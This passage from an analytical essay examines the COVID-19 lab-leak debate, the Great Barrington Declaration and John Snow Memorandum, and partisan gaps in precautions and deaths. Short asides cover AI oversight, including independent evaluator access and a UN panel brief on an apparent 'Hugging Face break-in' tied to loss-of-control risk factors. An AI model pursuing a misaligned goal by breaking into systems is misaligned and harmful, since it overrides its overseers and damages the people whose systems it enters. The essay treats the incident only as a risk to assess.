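The evidence for a cover-up is weaker. Andersen told a journal that Farrar, Fauci and Collins had prompted the work, but he testified that Fauci had encouraged him to write a paper if he thought the virus came from a laboratory. Democrats on the subcommittee said that Farrar had convened the February call, that Fauci and Collins hardly spoke on it, and that neither drafted the paper. Wenstrup pointed out that in April Collins was dismayed that the paper had not ended the leak theory and asked Fauci what more they could do. This shows that Collins wanted the public to reject the theory, but not that he knew of a leak.

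### What the evidence could support in March 2020

Whether the dismissal was premature depends on the evidence available then, not on which origin proves true. Andersen and colleagues were more confident than their evidence allowed, even if researchers later find the virus's direct ancestor in a farmed animal. An animal origin was still a sensible best guess in March 2020, and a laboratory notebook proving a leak wouldn't change that.

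A rough calculation shows how much they could learn from the genome. It updates probabilities as in the airborne example, but for three explanations at once. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by how likely such a genome would be if that explanation were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that natural spillover starts with a probability of 70% and each kind of accident with 15%. Suppose also that such a genome is ten times less likely if researchers altered the virus.

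| Explanation | Before seeing the genome | After seeing the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | 70% | 81% |
| Accident with an unaltered virus | 15% | 17% |
| Accident with an altered virus | 15% | 2% |

The genome nearly rules out an altered virus, but the chance of some kind of accident is still 19%. A scientist who started with only 5% for each kind of accident would end at about 6% for the two combined and might fairly call a leak implausible. But most of that confidence would come from the starting assumption rather than the genome.

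In March 2020 there were reasons to start with either a high or a low probability of a laboratory leak. The outbreak had begun in a city with a leading bat coronavirus laboratory, and SARS had escaped from laboratories before. But dangerous coronaviruses had previously reached people through animals, and many of the first patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan. Andersen and colleagues could have said that the virus showed no sign of engineering and probably came from an animal, but that its genome could not rule out a laboratory accident. Their conclusion went further, so the dismissal was premature even if the virus did come from the market.

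### Facebook's rule and the reversal of May 2021

Nearly a year later, on 8 February 2021, Facebook began to enforce part of this apparent consensus. After consulting WHO and other health organisations, it added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the false claims it would remove. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*, a post that Facebook kept updating, Rosen (2020) warned that the company might remove accounts and groups that repeatedly shared such claims.

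Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021) later described an accidental leak as an idea Facebook had banned. Facebook's written rule was narrower, as the table shows, although moderators may have applied it more broadly. Facebook could also label and demote other posts about the virus's origin if fact-checkers rated them false.

| Statement | Engineered virus | Accident with an unaltered virus |
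|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* letter, February 2020 | Condemned as a conspiracy theory | Unclear, though readers took it as condemned |
| *Nature Medicine* paper, March 2020 | Rejected, with reasons | Called implausible, without separate discussion |
| Facebook's rule, February 2021 | Removed | Not covered by the wording |

On 14 May 2021, *Science* published "Investigate the origins of COVID-19", a letter from 18 scientists. They wrote that an accidental release and natural spillover both "remain viable", and complained that a joint WHO-China study had given only four of its 313 pages to the possibility of a laboratory accident. On 26 May, President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days. The same day, Facebook dropped its 107-day-old rule, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts.

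No decisive evidence about the virus had appeared that month. Opinion moved mainly because respected scientists and a Democratic president now treated an accident as a serious possibility. Facebook had relied on expert opinion to decide what was false, so it could no longer defend its rule once experts visibly disagreed. Removing posts also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when an apparent consensus is weak. Posts that call for violence or advise drinking bleach can do immediate harm, so the case for removing them is much stronger than the case for removing claims about an unsettled historical question.

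### The evidence since then

The best scientific evidence, which Garry summarised for Congress, now favours the Huanan market. Most of the earliest known patients lived close to the market, including those who neither worked nor shopped there, and there was no similar cluster around the Wuhan institute. Positive samples from the market were concentrated in the corner where traders sold live mammals. The stall with the most positive samples also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs and civets, which can catch this kind of virus. Michael Worobey, who had signed the *Science* letter, led one of the studies that identified the market as the early centre of the outbreak.

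Garry compared the animal traces to a smoking gun with the suspect's DNA on it. That comparison is too strong, because the traces show that susceptible animals had been at the stall but not that the animals were infected. The authorities removed those animals before anyone could test them. George Gao, a former director of China's disease control agency, said the market might only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere, though Andersen testified that the data did not fit this. Doctors looking for early cases may also have concentrated on people near the market.

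The case for a leak is more circumstantial. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance asked DARPA, a US military research agency, to fund work with the Wuhan institute that included inserting cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. DARPA rejected the proposal, which became public in 2021. Andersen argued that the work would have taken place in the United States and involved a different site. The proposal makes such research seem less far-fetched than it did in March 2020, but does not show that anyone in Wuhan did it. Andersen and colleagues had neither the proposal nor the later market studies when they wrote, so neither can show whether their conclusion was justified at the time.

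Official bodies have reached different conclusions.

| Body | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, as of July 2023 | Four favoured natural transmission with low confidence. Two favoured a laboratory origin, one with moderate and one with low confidence. |
| House subcommittee's final report, December 2024 | The virus most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan. |
| CIA, January 2025 | A research-related origin is more likely than a natural one (low confidence). |
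| German foreign intelligence, in an assessment from 2020 that newspapers revealed in March 2025 | The probability of a laboratory accident is 80–95%. |
| WHO's scientific advisory group, June 2025 | The available evidence favours spillover from animals, but the group could not investigate or exclude a leak because China had not supplied the information it needed. |

"Low confidence" means that an agency considers its information thin or unreliable, so two agencies can disagree without either being sure. The German figure looks much more certain, but outsiders cannot check its basis. The House Oversight Committee's (2024) conclusion came from a Republican majority that had already accused the paper's authors of a cover-up. WHO's advisers give the fairest summary because they say which way the evidence leans and what is missing.

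The disclosures of 2026 have mostly concerned how officials and scientists behaved, and they do not replace samples from the animals or records from the laboratory. In June Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, alleged that Fauci had influenced the intelligence agencies' assessments and had denied such contacts under oath (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). In November a retired CIA officer disputed a claim by Gabbard's former office that it could not release more records (Kamb, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, 2026).

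### Public belief and trust

In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans thought the virus had arisen naturally, 23% thought it had been made deliberately in a laboratory, and 6% thought it had been made accidentally in one. Three years later, in a Quinnipiac University poll, 64% said a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic and 22% said natural transmission from animals had. The questions differed, but wording alone cannot explain so large a shift. Dismissing the laboratory-leak hypothesis early did not leave the public with a lasting belief in a natural origin.

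It is harder to show that the episode lowered trust in scientists. Bahry (2023) argues in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that playing down a laboratory origin too early undermined trust, and that later denials of having done so made the damage worse. *Breaking Trust*, a review of American officials' communication during the pandemic, also counts the episode as a failure, but it repeats some contested allegations as fact. Neither work measures the effect on trust. Raul Ruiz, the senior Democrat at the 2023 hearing, blamed the damage on unproven accusations against scientists. Both explanations could be partly right, and surveys of general confidence in science cannot distinguish between them. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that overconfidence can worsen a loss of trust, but it did not involve an accusation of concealment.

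Like virologists, many of the people who know most about advanced AI have a stake in whether the public thinks their work is dangerous. Employees of AI companies may hold shares, and staff at safety organisations may depend on donors who are worried about AI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This goes further than declaring an interest, because METR can contradict Anthropic using what its staff have seen inside the company. If Daszak had honestly declared his stake, *The Lancet*'s readers would still have had to rely on his account. A redaction could still remove something important, so readers need to know where METR has made redactions and why. Anthropic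 also chooses who receives this access, and its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

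## The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020, scientists disagreed publicly about how to live with the virus. The Great Barrington Declaration called for people at low risk to return to normal life while governments protected those at high risk. The John Snow Memorandum called for keeping infections low everywhere until vaccines arrived. The Declaration was right that older people were at much higher risk, but nobody had shown that its plan to protect them could work, and Britain gave its first vaccinations only nine weeks after the Declaration appeared. Thousands of scientists and doctors signed each text, but nobody could tell from the signature counts what experts in general believed.

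### The two texts

Three professors wrote the Declaration: Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard; Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford; and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a libertarian think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, hosted them. According to Catholic Business Journal's *Focused Protection from COVID-19*, they wrote the text between 2 and 4 October, then emailed a few colleagues asking them to co-sign, and most agreed.

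The *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) proposed a policy it called "Focused Protection". Nursing homes would employ staff who had already had the virus, and frequently test other staff and all visitors. Retired people would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors when possible. Everyone who was not vulnerable would go back to normal at once, with schools, restaurants, sport and the arts open. The infections that followed would build immunity in the population until the vulnerable were safer too. The Declaration did not suggest that anyone should try to get infected, and it told everybody to wash their hands and stay at home when sick. It did not mention masks or contact tracing.

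*The Lancet* published the reply on 14 October. Its 31 authors named it after John Snow, the physician who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. In *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020) called the idea of relying on infections among low-risk people "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They wanted governments to suppress the virus, with restrictions where necessary, and then keep it down by testing, tracing and isolating. Dominic Pimenta, a doctor and one of the 31, wrote that lockdowns were a last resort and that the split among scientists was manufactured.

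| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 | 31 |
| Where it appeared | Its own website, 5 October 2020 | *The Lancet*, 14 October 2020 |
| Who should change their behaviour | Mainly the vulnerable and those who care for them | Everyone |
| What would end the emergency | Immunity from infection, with or without a vaccine | Vaccines and treatments |
| Early count of professional signatures | Almost 6,300 by 7 October | More than 6,900 |

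The BMJ reported the Declaration's early signature count, and the Memorandum's count comes from an undated online copy of the document. Members of the public could also sign the Declaration, and its website showed about 937,000 signatures in August 2023.

### The case for focused protection

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya began their argument with age, writing that COVID-19 was more than a thousand times as likely to kill the old and infirm as the young. That was about right, and later evidence has not changed the estimate much. Alwan and colleagues did not dispute this difference, but objected that people infected with the virus were several times as likely to die as people infected with seasonal flu, and that it could leave young, healthy people with a persisting illness, now called long COVID. Both objections were correct, but they do not weaken the case for giving the old special protection.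 The number of people who needed protecting was a bigger problem for the Declaration. Alwan and colleagues put it at up to 30% of the population in some regions.

The outcome then depends on how well the shielding works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 million people and an epidemic stops once 60% of them have caught the virus. A fifth of the population is vulnerable, and the virus kills 3% of the vulnerable people it infects and 0.05% of the others.

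| Share of vulnerable people infected | Share of other people infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 30,000 |
| 15% | 71% | 119,000 |
| 30% | 68% | 207,000 |
| 60% (no shielding) | 60% | 384,000 |

Perfect shielding would prevent more than 90% of the deaths. Shielding that only halves infections among the vulnerable would still save about 177,000 lives compared with an unchecked epidemic, which helps explain why the Great Barrington Declaration called its approach compassionate. But that partial shielding would lead to far more deaths than a policy that keeps most people uninfected until they can be vaccinated. The two sides disagreed partly about which comparison to make.

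Shielding is also hardest when the rest of society is back to normal. Someone who cuts their contacts by two thirds is no safer if each remaining contact is three times as likely to be infected. Nurses, carers and grandchildren are in the group that the Declaration said should return to normal life. William Hanage, a Harvard epidemiologist and one of the 31, pointed out that testing had just failed to keep the virus out of the White House. Kulldorff answered that some old people would still be infected, but fewer, because more of the infections would be among the young.

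He may have been right about the direction of the effect, but neither he nor his co-authors estimated its size. They wrote that public health professionals could draw up detailed measures, including some for multigenerational households, but did not supply any. Britain's experience in the spring had been discouraging, since SPI-B's data suggested that many people asked to shield were still meeting friends or relatives.

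The plan also depended on infection leaving people immune for long enough. Gupta spoke of the three months it would take for the virus to "sweep through the population". Alwan and colleagues accurately wrote that it was "unclear" how long protection lasted, but they also wrote that there was "no evidence for lasting protective immunity". The second wording had the same weakness as the denial of airborne spread. The virus was less than a year old, so nobody could yet have had evidence of immunity that lasted for years.

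People who had been infected kept considerable protection against severe illness, but new variants, especially Omicron, reinfected many of them. The Declaration defined herd immunity as the point where the rate of new infections is stable. This is looser than the usual definition, which is the level of immunity above which an outbreak shrinks. The rate can be stable but high, in which case vulnerable people who left isolation would still be exposed to the virus repeatedly.

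The two sides agreed more than they appeared to about the harm done by restrictions. The Great Barrington Declaration listed missed childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings, worse outcomes for heart disease and declining mental health, with the heaviest burden on the young and the working class. The John Snow Memorandum accepted that lockdowns had damaged health and the economy, and later research has tended to support the Declaration's warning about closing schools. However, some of the listed harms came from the epidemic as well as from the restrictions. Hospitals full of COVID-19 patients cancel screenings whether or not there is a lockdown, and the Declaration's policy would have produced more patients, at least for a while.

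### The vaccines arrive

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote that keeping the restrictions until a vaccine was available would cause irreparable damage. Hulme, one of the first co-signers, explained the decision to sign in *COVID-19* and expected any vaccine to come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. Five weeks after the Declaration appeared, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, and American regulators authorised the vaccine three days later.

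The imminent arrival of a vaccine mattered more than any other development because it changed what restrictions could achieve. If no vaccine is coming, a government that prevents an infection in November may only be postponing it until March. Once a vaccine is weeks away, many postponed infections never happen, or happen to people who are much less likely to die.

It would be unfair to judge the Declaration only by this, because nobody knew in early October that the trials would succeed. Alwan and colleagues correctly predicted vaccines within months, but they were also lucky. Still, several candidates were already in late-stage trials, so there was a good chance of learning more by the new year. A government that held infections down could still switch to focused protection in January if the vaccines failed, while a government that had let the virus spread could not undo the infections.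 The three could rightly reply that a child's lost months of school are irreversible too, but that is an argument for opening schools first rather than opening everything at once.

Most governments did end up using age to decide who needed protection most, by vaccinating old people first and relaxing restrictions afterwards.

### "Take down"

Many officials and health organisations condemned the Declaration. Fauci called it "total nonsense", and Chris Whitty told a parliamentary committee that it was "dangerously flawed". On 8 October Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to Fauci that the proposal from "fringe epidemiologists" was getting a lot of attention and even had a Nobel laureate's signature. He wanted "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". The email became public in December 2021.

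Part of this request was ordinary, since scientists are supposed to criticise weak premises in print, and the premise about shielding was weak. Collins did not ask anyone to silence the authors, and the email does not show that he had a hand in the Memorandum, which appeared six days later. But he led the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and he described the Declaration to the *Washington Post* as "a fringe component of epidemiology". An academic who shared some of its doubts would have had reason to keep quiet after hearing that. "Fringe" was also a judgement about the people who held these views and how many of them there were, and nobody had polled epidemiologists. That April, Collins had wanted the laboratory-leak theory put to rest in much the same way.

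In April 2021 YouTube removed a recorded discussion between the declaration's three authors and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, because of what participants had said about masks for children. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit accusing federal officials of pressing internet companies to remove such material. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction, so it did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

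The Great Barrington Declaration was unwelcome on some platforms but influential with some governments. Gupta, who co-wrote it, had co-signed a letter to Boris Johnson in September 2020 recommending a similar policy, and President Trump's White House welcomed the declaration's ideas.

Harvard dismissed Kulldorff in 2024. Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job at the NIH on 1 April 2025 and was also acting director of the CDC from February to August 2026. People from both sides of the dispute have therefore led the CDC, since Rochelle Walensky, who ran it from 2021 to 2023, was one of the Memorandum's 31 authors.

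In June 2025, close to 500 NIH employees, some of them anonymous, published the Bethesda Declaration, a title that echoed the Great Barrington Declaration. They asked Bhattacharya to restore grants that the agency had delayed or ended "for political reasons". Some of the disruption had begun before he arrived. He replied that the letter contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive, which was more courteous than the response he had received in 2020. That August, the Supreme Court let many of the cancellations stand while the lawsuits continued. His appointment and the dispute that followed don't show whether focused protection would have worked, because presidents choose NIH directors partly for their politics.

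### Citations and followers

In February 2022 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis tried to test whether the Declaration was a minority view. In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), he compared the most prominent signatories of both texts, counting how many were among the most cited scientists in their fields and how many had large Twitter followings.

| | Declaration (47 people) | Memorandum (34 people) |
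|---|---|---|
| Top-cited over their career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| More than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 (6%) | 10 (29%) |

He also drew 30 names at random from each of the longer signatory lists and found five top-cited scientists among the Declaration's 30 and three among the Memorandum's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AIER used the study to argue that Twitter followings explained how the Memorandum's signatories had made the other side look like oddballs.

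The figures show that some eminent scientists signed the Declaration, but they don't answer the question the study set out to examine. In a blog post, *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians*, the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman (2022) points out that measuring the eminence of people who signed reveals nothing about the opinions of experts who did not. Ioannidis also ranked people within each of 30 fields, so a much-cited chemist counted as much as a much-cited epidemiologist.

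The study's most notorious feature was the "Kardashian index", which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number that their citations would predict:

*K* = *F* / (43.3 × *C*^0.32)

*F* is the number of followers and *C* the number of citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations is predicted to have about 825 followers, so 50,000 followers give an index of about 61. Because the exponent is small, ten times as many citations only about double the predicted following, so a high score mostly means that somebody is popular on Twitter. Orac (the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski) objects in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* (2022) that the index was invented as satire and that neither Ioannidis nor the reviewers seemed to notice. Gelman first read the whole article as a joke about measures of eminence, but his commenters persuaded him that it was partly serious. Ioannidis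 had signed neither the Declaration nor the Memorandum, though Gelman describes him as a backer of the Declaration.

### What signatures can show

Ioannidis had made a much better argument before either petition appeared. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, published on the day work on the Declaration began, Ioannidis (2020) accepted petitions as a way to press an ethical or social cause but not as evidence for a scientific claim. He called counting signatures an appeal to popularity and said that invoking the signatories' credentials was also a fallacy, which seems inconsistent with his 2022 study.

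Signatures are a poor guide to opinion because people choose whether to sign. If a field has *N* members, a share *a* of them agree with a petition and a share *s* of those who agree sign it, the count is

*N* × *a* × *s*

Suppose that 20% of a field of 10,000 people agree with one petition and 70% agree with its rival. If 40% of the smaller group and 10% of the larger group sign, the minority petition gets 800 signatures and its rival gets 700. People who feel that journals and officials are ignoring them, as Gupta said she did, have more reason to sign. The actual totals were very small compared with the number of people who could have signed. The world has more than ten million doctors, so 6,300 names are fewer than one in a thousand.

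It was also unclear who had signed the Declaration. Anyone could register on its website as a "medical practitioner" or a scientist by ticking a box. PolitiFact reports that a British broadcaster found entries such as "Dr. Johnny Bananas", and that the organisers later made the signatures private. Bhattacharya said the organisers lacked the resources to check each signature. Outsiders had no way to tell how many names were false, though a few pranks do not mean that most were.

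The Declaration's named co-signers, whose identities were not in doubt, varied widely in expertise. They included epidemiologists and immunologists, but also a professor of finance, a philosopher of mental health, the human geographer Mike Hulme and Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Simon Wood also signed, and critics of the UK inquiry cite his estimates when discussing the timing of the first lockdown. The group behind the Memorandum was also mixed. The Global Sepsis Alliance, which endorsed the Memorandum, lists psychology and health policy among the group's disciplines.

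Some mixing of fields among the signatories is sensible, because an epidemiologist may know little about how school closures affect children. But each signature then also counts as support for claims that the signatory is not qualified to judge. Someone who studies self-harm, for example, can say something useful about isolation but has no special expertise in how long immunity lasts.

Both texts also combined facts with values. The Great Barrington Declaration cited a thousandfold difference in risk, which anyone can check, and made the moral judgement that keeping students out of school is "a grave injustice". Alwan and colleagues cited fatality rates and called isolating large numbers of people for long periods "highly unethical". A signatory cannot accept one sentence and reject the next. If each signatory has a 90% chance of agreeing with each of four claims, and the chances are independent,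 only about 66% agree with all four. Ioannidis cites a survey of scientists who had signed a petition against the use of "statistical significance". Several had not read the petition before it was published, and many disagreed with parts of it.

A petition can show that a view has some qualified supporters. In October 2020 that was useful to know, because people might otherwise have thought that no serious epidemiologist opposed the restrictions. It also cast some doubt on the "scientific consensus" claimed in the Memorandum's title. Alwan and colleagues included airborne spread over longer distances in that consensus, about six months before WHO called such spread important. They were right about the virus, but by "consensus" they meant what they thought the evidence supported, not what every expert or agency accepted.

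### Informing people or recruiting them

The dispute between the two texts was narrower than the publicity suggested. Both groups wanted to protect the vulnerable and thought that lockdowns did harm. They disagreed mainly about whether shielding could work while the virus spread freely among everyone else, and about how long a vaccine would take. Neither text gave readers much help with those questions. The Declaration didn't estimate how many vulnerable people would be infected, and the Memorandum gave no figure for the harm that further restrictions would do.

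Most people presumably met the petitions through headlines and signature counts, from which they could learn only that there were two camps. They could then pick the camp whose policy they already preferred and quote its professors, much as commenters on the CDC's Facebook page had done with the mask advice. Sandman and Lanard recommend being open about disagreement. A joint document listing what the two sides agreed on, what they disputed and what evidence would change their minds would have come much closer to this than two rival petitions. An anonymous survey of epidemiologists, with a separate question for each premise, could have replaced the signature counts.

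AI experts have taken rival public positions too. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio and the actor Stephen Fry. The signatures don't show how many AI researchers want a ban, so Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed too much when he said that "experts want to ban it" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). In September 2026, members of a UN scientific panel on AI seemed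 to disagree as well. Bengio, its co-chair, warned that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in the Hugging Face break-in. At an event in New York, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's statement that AI developers thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. But at the same event Bengio also wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. The panel's joint brief on the break-in does this, which gives readers more information than a choice between Bengio and Barral would. As described in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk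 Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

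## How precautions and trust in experts divided by party

By October 2020, when scientists published their rival petitions, Republicans and Democrats had been taking different precautions for about seven months. Republicans met more people, wore masks less often and were later less likely to get vaccinated. Once vaccines were available to all adults, registered Republicans in two large states also died at higher rates than registered Democrats. Signals from politicians probably explain part of these differences. Republicans also lost far more trust in scientists than Democrats did, but it is doubtful how much this changed what people did.

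### Cues from Congress

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or party that supporters use to form their views. Following a party's lead saves people the work of studying an issue and confirms their loyalty to the party, according to research summarised in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020). Cues should matter most when an issue is new and hard to judge, as COVID-19 was in early 2020.

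Green and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, studied the tweets that members of Congress sent as the pandemic began. They measured polarization by how reliably a computer could tell an author's party from the text and date of a tweet. By this measure, polarization peaked in mid-February, before most Americans had changed their daily lives. Democrats mentioned the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses.

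The politicians' tweets differed mostly in emphasis. A congressman who worried about restaurants wasn't saying that the virus was harmless, though President Trump's assurances that winter came closer to that. The timing fits the idea that supporters took their cues from politicians, but politicians also write what they think their supporters want to read, so tweets alone can't show which group influenced the other.

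### Phones, contacts and masks

Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much people cut their movements and their visits to non-essential businesses. Between March and May 2020, counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 reduced both by 14% less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote predicted its distancing better than its COVID-19 case count, income or population density did. The gap grew over this period, although the researchers had expected it to shrink as the danger became obvious. Counties where more people watched Fox News also distanced less.

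Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health urged caution about *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* because partisanship and distancing are both hard to measure. County data don't show how individuals vote or behave, and people in rural counties may have to drive further for groceries regardless of how they vote.

Surveys of individuals avoid part of this problem. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* (Soria, Dorélien and colleagues, 2026) analysed what Americans reported about their contacts, masks and vaccinations in the first 13 months of the pandemic. The last column of the table adjusts for age, race, education, household size and other personal characteristics, and for the county's politics, death rate and mask rules.

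| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Republicans compared with Democrats, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily contacts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 more |
| Wore a mask (among people with contacts) | 54.8% | 53.8% | 65.6% | 7.5 points lower |
| Vaccinated by May 2021 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 74.0% | about 16 points lower |

Comparing Republicans and Democrats in similar circumstances and similar places shrinks the gap in mask-wearing by about a third but hardly changes the gap in vaccination. Independents, who have no party to follow, wore masks as rarely as Republicans, so Democrats may have been responding to a cue in favour of masks as much as Republicans were responding to one against them.

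*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data with more than 13,000 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. The gap between the parties lasted throughout, even among people whose health put them at higher risk of dying.

Soria and colleagues estimated how much such differences could matter by putting their figures on contacts and masks into a standard epidemic model, which tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. They simulated an imaginary respiratory virus in a population split equally between Republicans, Democrats and Independents who mixed at random. After a year, Republicans had suffered 15% more infections than Democrats, and their infections had peaked 21% higher. When Republicans made up half the population and people mixed mainly within their own party, the excess rose to 31%. If everybody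 had behaved as cautiously as the most cautious group, Republican deaths would have fallen by 25% and Democratic deaths by 12%. Democrats would have benefited because they would have met fewer infected people.

### Vaccination and deaths

Cues from party politicians explain the gap in vaccination less well than the gap in distancing. *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 tweets that state and federal legislators sent between February and December 2020. Republican legislators were more likely than Democratic ones to celebrate the speed of vaccine development and the success of Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine programme. If voters simply copied their party's politicians, Republican voters should have been keen to get vaccinated.

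One possible reason they were not is that most of the vaccination campaign took place under President Biden, so the other party was asking them to get vaccinated. Another is that many already had doubts about vaccines. In experiments from before the pandemic, Trump voters were more worried about vaccination than other Americans, and reading Trump's old anti-vaccine posts made people more worried than reading his posts about golf. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* (Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues, 2026) describes these experiments and also cites later studies in which Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 had a positive effect on Republicans. A politician's cue can therefore move supporters in either direction, but their existing beliefs can weaken its effect, including beliefs they took from the same politician.

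The best evidence on deaths comes from Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*. They matched voter registrations from 2017 with death records in Florida and Ohio, and examined 538,159 deaths among people aged 25 and over between March 2020 and December 2021. For each party they calculated

excess death rate = (actual deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

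where the expected number came from the same party's deaths before the pandemic. This removes any lasting difference in health between the parties. Before all adults could get a vaccine, there was no clear gap between the two excess death rates. Afterwards the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher, or 43% higher in relative terms.

The 43% is the difference in excess deaths and is easy to mistake for the difference in total deaths, which was about 7%. If 7.7 points is 43% of the Democratic excess death rate, that rate must have been about 18%, which puts the Republican rate at about 26%. Deaths were therefore about 1.18 times the expected level among Democrats and 1.26 times among Republicans. Because so many people were dying in this period, a 7% difference still meant a large number of deaths.

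Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone died of, and they left out voters registered with no party, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. The gap was wider in counties with low vaccination rates, which suggests that differences in vaccination caused it. But the gap appeared mainly in Ohio, according to Michigan Public, and the reason Florida was so different is not obvious.

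*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) suggests that COVID-19 does not explain the whole health gap between conservatives and liberals. The study followed Americans who had been at school in the mid-1990s. In 2008–2009, the conservatives and liberals among them were about equally healthy on measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol. By 2016–2018 the most conservative were the least healthy, partly because less healthy people had become more conservative. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2% of the "very liberal" died of heart disease, cancer or other internal causes. The rate among the "very conservative" was 1.14 percentage points higher (plausible range 0.2 to 2.1), and COVID-19 did not account for all of the difference.

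If conservatives' health was already getting worse, comparing Republicans with their own past would make the pandemic look somewhat deadlier for them than it was. But a slow decline would not explain why the gap opened in the spring of 2021, just as vaccines became available to everyone. Also, Elder and O'Brian studied people in their early forties, while most of the deaths in Florida and Ohio were among older people. Vaccination is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap that Wallace and colleagues found.

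The lack of a clear gap before then is a problem for the epidemic model. Republicans were already meeting more people and wearing fewer masks in 2020, so the model implies that more of them should have died. Perhaps other differences, such as where Democrats lived and what jobs they did, offset this. In these two states, at least, party differences in vaccination seem to have caused more deaths than party differences in distancing or masks.

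### Testing who proposes a policy

Comparisons between Republicans and Democrats can't isolate the effect of a cue, because the two groups differ in many other ways. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with an experiment run in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two plans. One had strict rules and an 18-month lockdown aimed mainly at keeping cases down, and the other had looser rules and a 6-month lockdown aimed more at economic recovery. The experiment randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including WHO.

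Across all seven countries combined, people liked a plan more when their own side proposed it than when the other side proposed the same plan. Plans from experts or a coalition divided people less and won broader support. The effect was larger in Sweden than in the United States, where it was not unusually strong. A follow-up in the United States that autumn, about whether to share vaccines with other countries, gave similar results.

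Flores and colleagues asked people how much they liked and trusted each group of proposers before showing them a plan. Each extra point of warmth towards the proposer, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 0.2 points more support for the plan. The relationship is modest, and because the study didn't randomly assign people's feelings, it doesn't prove that dislike of the other side caused the effect.

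The experiment shows that a politician's name can split opinion on an otherwise identical policy. The practical advice for a health agency is to have experts or a cross-party group present policies to the public. Flores and colleagues add that this works only while people see the experts as non-partisan. The experiment took place in the first summer of the pandemic, when Republicans had more confidence in scientists than they did later, so it might turn out differently in the United States today.

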